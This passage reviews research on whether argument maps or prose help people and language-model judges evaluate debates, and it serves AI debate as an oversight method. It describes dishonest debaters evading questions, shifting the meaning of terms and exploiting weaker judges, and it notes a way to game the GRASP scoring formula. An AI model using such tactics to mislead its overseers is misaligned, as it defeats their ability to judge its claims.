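Dwyer also tested people who only read maps. In the first experiment, 400 students had ten minutes to study arguments from Robert Horn's map of the dispute over whether computers can think. Some saw them as a map and others as prose, in versions with 30 or 50 statements. A later experiment gave students 15 minutes to study arguments about the biological causes of aggression and tested them again a week later. Dwyer randomly assigned the students to a format and length. The table shows average scores for recalling reasons and objections. The first row is for a coloured map, with green boxes for reasons and red ones for objections. Scores for a black-and-white version were about the same.

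| Test | 30 statements, prose | 30 statements, map | 50 statements, prose | 50 statements, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, immediately (out of 28) | 6.4 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Aggression, immediately (out of 24) | 7.8 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Aggression, a week later (out of 24) | 6.3 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Readers remembered more from maps in both immediate tests. After a week, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Only 199 of the 286 students in the aggression experiment took the later test, and the smaller sample also made any difference harder to detect.

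The length of the argument affected scores more than the format did. Every student took the same test, which covered only statements that appeared in both the shorter and longer versions. The 20 extra statements in the longer version lowered scores for both map and prose readers. Dwyer had expected maps to help more with longer arguments, but found no reliable sign of this. With 50 statements, the map's advantage was larger in the first experiment but smaller in the aggression experiment. A debater could therefore make important claims harder to remember by adding unimportant ones, whichever format the judge reads.

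The test may also have favoured maps a little. Students saw a statement followed by "Because" or "But" and had to supply the missing reason or objection. A map shows these connections, while a reader of prose has to work them out.

Dwyer collected the maps and texts before testing the students, so they had to rely on memory. A debate judge can normally keep the transcript open and may not need to remember much. A map also keeps people from losing track of a point, as one of Alexander's readers said, but a written transcript does too.

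### Understanding which side a claim helps

The first experiment also included a comprehension test, which Dwyer repeated with 131 other students. Students read 12 statements from the material and said whether each supported or opposed the claim that computers can think. Guessing would give an average score of 6. The ten groups in the two experiments averaged between 6.5 and 7.4, and the format made no statistically significant difference. In the repeat, the averages were slightly higher for prose than for maps.

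This null result matters more for debate than the gains in memory, since a judge who can't tell which side a claim helps will have trouble choosing a winner. But it doesn't prove that maps can't help people tell. The students were new to maps and knew a test was coming, so they may have concentrated on memorising. They also had to answer without the map in front of them.

The maps' colours may have caused some of the difficulty. An objection to an objection is red even though it helps the main claim, like a con to a con on Kialo, so a reader who remembers only the colour will put it on the wrong side. A map for a debate judge could avoid this by using colour to show which debater each claim helps.

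Verbal reasoning ability predicted comprehension in both experiments, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.45. For an organisation choosing between better judges and better diagrams, these results favour better judges.

### Finding mistakes in a graph

In two recent experiments, people evaluated reasoning while they could still see it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 125 people to one of four explanation formats. Each person judged whether ten solutions to school mathematics problems were correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

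| Format | Error detection | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph was 12 points better than plain text, and interactive text was 7 points better. Interactive text and the graph both had a summary of the problem, used a consistent colour for each quantity and revealed the solution one step at a time, so only the remaining 5 points can be due to the graph itself. With about 31 people using each format, a difference of that size may not be reliable.

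The graph showed how each number in a calculation led to the next. It had no attacks or competing conclusions, so it was also not an argument map. The researchers drew on a collection of 500 solutions, 450 of which contained a deliberately inserted error. The study therefore shows more about whether people notice mistakes than about whether they wrongly reject sound reasoning, which a debate judge must also avoid.

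The graphs in Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, are closer to argument maps. A language model answered a question and built a map of its reasons and objections, and the program then presented the map's content as either text or an interactive graph. The 204 participants had to decide how far to trust the model. Their trust was well calibrated if they relied on the model when it was right and not when it was wrong. The results depended on the kind of question:

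| Questions | Effect of the graph on calibration | How participants rated the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | Better | More demanding and less satisfying |
| Visual reasoning | Worse | More engaging and helpful |

Most debates are verbal, so this is some of the best evidence that a graph could help a judge. The benefit was larger on harder questions and for people more inclined to think analytically. But in both cases the participants preferred the format that led to worse decisions, so a designer who asks judges which format they like could choose the wrong one. Preferences also vary. The users in Zhou and colleagues' experiment preferred the graph. *Knowledge-driven enhancements for task composition in bioinformatics* reports an older evaluation of a program that generates arguments about biological data, in which nine users preferred a graph and eight preferred text.

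Wang and colleagues had first tried a simpler design on ten people, most of them research scientists. Several found the graphs too large or too wordy, and one complained, "I still had to read a lot of text." Another suggested three or four layers of three to five nodes each, or 9 to 20 nodes in total, whereas the median debate on Kialo has 68 claims. The final version therefore shortens each node to a few words, with the full text available on demand, and hides some branches until the reader opens them.

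Shortening a claim to fit in a box can remove details that a debate judge needs. A judge who reads only "Barrier delays ambulances" won't know whether the delay is ten seconds or ten minutes. If the debaters write the labels, each has a reason to leave out qualifications that weaken its own claim.

### A false conclusion with a skilled defender

None of these experiments tested whether a map helps a reader reject a false conclusion when a capable opponent is defending it. Nobody defended the mistakes in the mathematics problems, and Dwyer's students were never asked whether computers can think. The reinstatement experiments compared people's verdicts with formal rules instead of with a known truth. These include *Reasoning on conflicting information*, in which young adults drew the attacks between arguments before judging them.

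An opponent could make a map less useful in ways that a random mistake cannot. It could put the false step where checking is hardest, surround it with true but unimportant claims, and leave out a doubtful premise. The judge would then see a tidy diagram in which every visible claim had support. Wang and colleagues warn that a graph can make flawed reasoning look more credible than it is. But a map might also reveal that an opponent has not answered an objection, because the objection would have nothing below it, whereas in prose a debater can hide that gap by writing fluently about something else.

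An experiment could show which effect is larger by randomly giving judges the same debate as prose, an outline or a map. It would need skilled debaters to defend both true and false answers, and judges who could consult the material throughout. It should include the outline because outlines did about as well as maps in Dwyer's studies and are much easier to produce. The experiment would need about 1,250 independent judgments for each format, four times as many as Zhou and colleagues collected, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 75% correct verdicts at the usual 5% significance level.

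## What judges do with graphs and with free text

When OpenAI ran debates between people in 2019, the debaters began with free text. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* why the team gave it up. One debater defended the right answer to a physics question and the other a wrong one. A typical question was what happens to the water level when a floating piece of ice with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

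### How free text failed

At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and online workers judged the transcripts. The team then found better judges and let them question the debaters. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably pick the right answer.

Dishonest debaters often got away with not answering questions. In one debate, the honest side asked whether its opponent's result would still hold if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side asked what "varying" meant and added a question of its own. Judges had trouble tracking which questions and objections had been answered, and in many debates each side ended up repeating its best point in new words. A dishonest debater could also divide the problem in a misleading way, so that each of its claims was true but together they led to the wrong answer. The honest debater then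 spent the debate attacking that case instead of making its own.

The team replaced free text with rules that produce something close to an argument graph. In each round, both debaters write an argument at the same time, making two to four claims in at most 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection, which then becomes part of their argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, so a debater can no longer change the subject. The judge decides the whole debate on the final round.

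The short claims caused a new problem. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. In an argument graph, "the displacement increases" would be one node supporting "the water spills over". If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill, so the arrow is wrong. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement stays the same, so the node is false. The dishonest debater could adopt whichever reading was not under attack.

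The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of the opponent taken from the moment the opponent wrote the claim. The copy didn't know which part of the argument would later be attacked, so it couldn't adjust its answer. If the dishonest debater always gave the same meaning, the honest one could attack the part of the argument that was false under that meaning, and if the answers varied, it could show the judge the contradiction. With human debaters, the team had to approximate the copies, for instance by returning to an earlier round when an answer had changed.

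These exchanges take place outside the text the judge reads, and a debater quotes them only when they matter. An argument graph could similarly show a short label on each node and store the definitions separately. The evidence for all this is practical experience. The team changed the rules whenever a debate failed and did not run a controlled comparison, so its account doesn't show how much each rule improved the judges' accuracy.

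### Four designs

Most later experiments use language models as judges. They combine prose and graphs in four ways:

- Prose only: the judge reads the arguments and gives a verdict.
- Hidden graph: the judge reads prose, and the researchers compare its answer with one they computed from a graph it has not seen.
- Visible graph: the judge sees the arguments and the links between them, then decides.
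- Computed verdict: a model assesses single arguments or pairs of arguments, and a formula turns those assessments into a result.

The experiments also use different standards for success. A judge may succeed by finding the true answer, predicting which side won over an audience, matching a formula or agreeing with other judges. A format can do well by one standard and badly by another.

### Prose debates with known answers

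The best benchmark for free text comes from tasks with known answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic agreed or disagreed and explained why, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic was assigned a position to defend. The study used 976 programming problems, with tests to check each program, and 120 puzzles, each with a hidden solution. For comparison, the proposer also argued for its answer without a critic.

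The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, in percentage points. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
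| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

The gain for the first pair of models fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In all three successful pairings, the judges approved fewer wrong solutions than before and rejected about as many right ones.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was not usefully better at this, and judges checked less when a critic was present. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had verified the solution itself 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one. With a critic, it otherwise tended to summarise what the debaters had said. Elasky and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

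Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference in the successful pairings, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. The argument graph of such a debate is tiny, with a solution at the root and, at most, an objection and its reasons below it. The grounded rule would reject the solution whenever the critic objected, so its score would exactly match the critic's own score as a classifier. The judges in the successful pairings came within three points of that score. But the rule would let a dishonest critic win every debate. The judge is useful because it can check the objection, for instance by working through an input on which the program supposedly fails, and it needs the text to do that.

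*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of at most 100 words. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading.

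| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement for people was statistically significant, but guessing would give 50%, so the judges still made many mistakes. The paper also reports the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not significant. The AI judges already knew far more of the answers, so they had less to gain. GPT-5.2's improvement was significant, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance.

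Weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no group method significantly helped the AI judges. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The opposite happened in diverse groups.

These results fit a broader worry that judges make systematic errors, which a dishonest debater could learn to exploit. Changing the format would help with only some of these errors. An argument graph may help a judge who has forgotten an objection, but it probably won't help one who is convinced from the start that supersonic airliners never existed.

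### Working out the graph from a dialogue

A judge who reads only prose might still work out which arguments attack or support each other. Sanayei and colleagues tested this with four older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. They used 19 online debates, averaging 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, which have 39, 33 and 11 arguments. They had a graph of each debate and act, but gave the models only a numbered list of the arguments in their original order.

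The models had to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest. The researchers compared each ranking with one from QuAD, the forerunner of DF-QuAD, which they ran with a base strength of 0.5 for every argument. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the same order as QuAD and 0 means no relation. Models told to reason step by step also had to list the attacks and supports between arguments. Each of these links counted as correct only if the model got both arguments and the type of link right.

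| Instructions | Ranking, online debates | Ranking, play | Links, online debates (F1) | Links, play (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| The same, with one worked example | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| The same, with three worked examples | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Longer debates were harder. With three worked examples, the correlation was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, but only 0.33 for the act with 39 and 0.28 for the act with 33. The researchers also rearranged the arguments without changing the links and retested Llama 3 70B. With three worked examples, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Regrouping a transcript by topic before showing it to a judge could therefore make it harder to follow, because the original order contains clues about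 which statement answers which.

An F1 of 0.71 for links is fairly good, especially since the models had to find them across a whole debate, though the arguments were already separated for them. It is less reassuring if a program then applies a yes-or-no rule such as the grounded rule, because one wrong link can reverse the verdict. In a debate with 12 links, a score of 0.71 could mean that three or four are missing and about as many are false.

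The ranking scores are harder to interpret, because the QuAD ranking does not depend on the arguments' content. With equal base strengths, "the mayor owns a bicycle shop" and "the barrier opens too slowly" get the same strength if neither has a reply. A judge who sensibly ranks the bicycle shop argument last would not score higher for it, and could score lower if that argument had a supporting reply. A low correlation may therefore reflect either good judgment or a failure to follow the structure.

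The scores may not hold for current models either. Llama 3.1 405B did better than the smaller Llama models. DeepSeek R1, which was trained specifically for reasoning, did about as well as the best of the other models on the play but worse than all of them on the online debates, where it often broke the required output format. Some models may also have seen the material in training, which would inflate their scores.

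### Scoring pairs and letting a formula rank them

GRASP, the system of Misra and colleagues, never asks a model to weigh the whole debate. The model sees two arguments at a time and scores how strongly one attacks the other, from 0 to 1. With w(y, x) for the score of y's attack on x, the formula for the strength s of an argument x is

s(x) = (1 + β · D(x)) / (1 + α · A(x))

A(x) adds up w(y, x) · s(y) over all attackers y of x. D(x) measures defence by adding up w(z, y) · w(y, x) · s(z) over every argument z that attacks an attacker y of x. The program starts with every strength at 1 and repeatedly moves each one most of the way towards the value the formula gives. The main experiments used α = 1 and β = 0.6.

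Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths converge if α and β are small enough. Their limit for α is 1/(4S), where S is the largest total of attack scores on any argument. In one of their debates, an argument about police searches had ten attackers with an average score of 0.42, which limits α to about 0.06. They used α = 1, far outside the range the proof covers, though they report that the program still converged.

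The bridge graph shows how the formula differs from the h-categoriser. If every attack scores 1, r has a strength of 0.74 in the full graph and 1.10 without the objection about the slow barrier. The h-categoriser gave 0.46 and 0.50, so GRASP is much more sensitive to an unanswered objection. But 1.10 is higher than the strength of c or d, which nobody has attacked, even though Misra and colleagues themselves say that an unattacked argument should not rank below an attacked one. The strength of r is this high because each answered objection adds 0.6 to the top of the fraction and only 0.5 to the bottom. With ten answered objections, r would rise to 1.17 under GRASP but fall to 0.17 under the h-categoriser. A debater could exploit this by arranging for weak objections to its own claims. Setting β to 0.5 would remove the effect in this graph.

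The test of GRASP used 7,000 arguments that five language models had written about 50 motions, such as requiring warrants for police searches. Some came in pools of 40 independent arguments, and others came in ten-turn debates of 20 arguments each. Six other models acted as judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Each judge ranked the arguments directly and also scored every pair for GRASP. The table shows the average agreement between judges, measured by Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

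| Source of the ranking | Pools | Ten-turn debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ranks the text directly | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| The same, with a definition of structural strength | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| GRASP | 0.62 | 0.63 |

In the pools, two judges put a pair of arguments in the same order 67% of the time when they ranked directly and 81% of the time with GRASP. Judges who ranked directly placed one argument for requiring warrants anywhere from fifth to twentieth, while with GRASP five judges put it first and one put it second. Agreement improved less at the top of the list, which matters most for choosing a winner. The overlap between two judges' top three arguments rose from 39% to 51% in the pools.

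The defence part of the formula contributes little to this agreement. One variant of GRASP orders the arguments almost exactly by the total of the attack scores against them, and its agreement in the pools is 0.60, so nearly all of the agreement seems to come from adding up pair scores. In a pool of 40, each total combines 39 separate judgments, which would smooth out many random errors, while a direct ranking is a single answer. A fairer test would also average many direct judgments of each argument. Scoring all the pairs in one such pool takes 1,560 assessments.

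The pair scores are informative. Misra and colleagues checked them on 152 points and counterpoints that people wrote for a debating website. The models gave an average score of 0.76 to a counterpoint's attack on its own point and 0.38 to attacks from elsewhere on the page. But the counterpoint was the highest-scoring attack on its point only 23% of the time.

Judges also disagreed about how many attacks a debate contains. In one debate, some gave a score above zero to 95–98% of the possible attacks, and others to only 50–65%. This disagreement may not change a ranking if the relative sizes of the scores are similar. But Dung's rules require a definite yes or no for each attack, so these judges' scores could produce very different graphs.

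Agreement between models doesn't guarantee truth, since they may share a mistake. GRASP scores also didn't predict what people found convincing. On 5,717 online debates, the side with the higher score won the readers' vote only about half the time, and the correlation with the vote margin was −0.009. Misra and colleagues take this as a sign that GRASP measures something other than persuasion. But the test is weaker than it looks, because a smaller classifier supplied the attack scores instead of the six judges, and poor attack scores could also produce this result.

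### Text, graph and formula on the same debates

Han and colleagues compared several designs using the same arguments. They also tested ArgLLM, a system that has a language model write arguments for and against a claim, estimate their strengths and pass them to a gradual semantics. Related systems rely less on the formal semantics. LLM-ASPIC+ extracts rules and preferences, finds the grounded extension and uses it to guide a language model, which gives the answer. ArgCheck, a fact-checking system, also leaves the final answer to a model.

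The comparison covered 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates in six collections. Among other things, the model had to predict whether a reply changed an online poster's mind, which side gained more support from a live audience, who won a US Supreme Court case, and whether Wikipedia editors decided to delete an article. The researchers removed any mention of the outcome.

In their own method, a separate copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash represented each selected speaker and wrote an argument for or against the proposed outcome. At depth two, each copy also wrote one argument supporting a first-level argument and one attacking it. With four speakers, this gives a tree of 13 nodes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored each argument and each link separately. A decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, took the original debate as input and provided the root's base strength. DF-QuAD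 then computed the verdict.

| Basis for the verdict | Depth one | Depth two |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the arguments as text | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| Model reads the graph, with the scores | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| DF-QuAD computes it from the graph | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| ArgLLM | 65.7% | 64.6% |

Without these extra arguments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74.4% of the time after reading the debate, and the decision model was right 77.0%.

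Giving the model a graph made little difference to its accuracy. It was slightly less accurate with the graph than with text at depth one, and 1.2 points more accurate at depth two, or about 25 more correct answers out of 2,186. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the version with the graph also included the scores and the decision model's estimate. A judge that ignored the graph and copied the estimate would have been right more often than the one that read both.

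Much of the computed verdict's accuracy comes from the same estimate. When Han and colleagues replaced it with a neutral 0.5, accuracy at depth two fell from 78.4% to 74.7%, about the same as reading the debate directly. The formula was 1.4 points more accurate than the estimate alone, a gain of 31 correct answers, mostly in cases where the decision model's confidence was low. When the estimate gave either verdict a probability of at least 80%, the formula corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

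ArgLLM scored about nine points lower than direct reading. It starts the root at 0.5 and gives each argument a single score that also covers its link. With the same two settings, Han and colleagues' method reached 72.4%, compared with ArgLLM's 64.6%. The remaining difference probably comes from what went into the graph, because ArgLLM's arguments didn't follow the individual speakers.

All these figures measure how well a system predicts an outcome. In a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the side in favour gained 19 points of audience support and the side against lost 4. Han and colleagues' method correctly predicted that the side in favour would gain more. That result is not evidence about whether sports authorities should allow the drugs. A system could even score higher on such a test by learning which bad arguments audiences like.

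### When the labels are true and false

Han and colleagues also tested fact-checking, where the correct answer is the true one. The model received ten pieces of retrieved evidence, and a decision model supplied the credibility scores that set the direction of the attacks. The table compares reading the evidence with two ways of using a graph. ArgRAG, another system, treats each piece of evidence as an argument and computes the claim's strength.

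| Basis for the verdict | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the evidence | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Decision model reads the evidence | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Language model reads it with credibility scores and grounded labels | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Formula computes it (ArgRAG) | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Formula computes it (Han and colleagues' debate method) | 69.5% | 76.4% | 84.0% |

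Computed verdicts did worse here than on the debates. Neither formula beat the decision model on any of the three collections, and only one of the six computed results beat the language model. Adding scores and labels to the full text worked better, but helped on only one collection.

One case shows how the labels can help. The question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the article below it attributed the injury to vomiting. The language model answered "yes" after reading the evidence alone. The decision model rated the article above the headline, so the article attacked the headline and the grounded extension left the headline out. When the language model was also given the scores and labels, it correctly answered "no".

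In most cases, though, the labels added nothing, because the grounded extension already contained every piece of evidence. This was true of 73% of the CONFACT cases, 82% of the AVeriTeC cases and 94% of the DeepFact-Bench cases. Han and colleagues then used the scores and labels only when the extension left something out. This beat plain reading by the language model on all three collections, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. They introduced this filter after studying results on the same collections, so it needs a test on new data. On CONFACT, labels without credibility scores lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.7%, so a judge who learns that a source has been ruled out may also need to know why.

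Fact-checking evidence differs from a debate because nobody wrote it to win the argument at hand. But these are the results here that compare prose with graphs using truth as the standard, and they give little reason to replace a reader with a formula.

### What prose keeps and what a graph keeps

The strongest argument for prose is that it contains the details a judge needs to check a claim. In a debate about a program, the critic might give an input on which the program fails. A graph node labelled "fails on some inputs" would omit that input, so the judge couldn't test it. Prose also keeps qualifications and the context that helps to fix the meaning of a term such as "the iceberg". If a debater changes that meaning mid-debate, a careful reader can compare the two passages.

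A graph records who has answered what, which judges in the 2019 debates struggled to track. It also makes a computed verdict easier to audit. If a proposal loses under GRASP, a person can look up which attack scores made it lose and dispute them one at a time. A model's written explanation of its verdict may not show what influenced the verdict. People may also find a graph easier to follow. Sanayei and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vesic and others. According to its title, graphical representation makes people comply better with the principles of gradual semantics, though people can comply with those principles and still reach a false conclusion.

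Showing the judge the full transcript and marking which objections have no reply would keep both kinds of information. The fact-checking results suggest that such marks would help only sometimes. The marks could also do harm if judges accepted them without checking, as the weaker judges in the programming debates tended to accept the critic's statements.

The marks would also have to distinguish a good reply from a bad one. Under Misra and colleagues' formal definition of structural strength, any attack on an objection neutralises it, however weak the attack. The GRASP formula is stricter because it uses the attack scores, but its result depends on the model that supplies them. Debaters could learn to influence that model, much as debaters in another 2026 experiment learned to exploit a weaker judge during training, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI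 Models Do Not*.

Evasion would be particularly easy to record wrongly. In the debate about ice, the dishonest side responded to the question about density by asking what it meant. A program that only checked for a response would mark the question as answered, and a judge would have to read the exchange to see that it was not.
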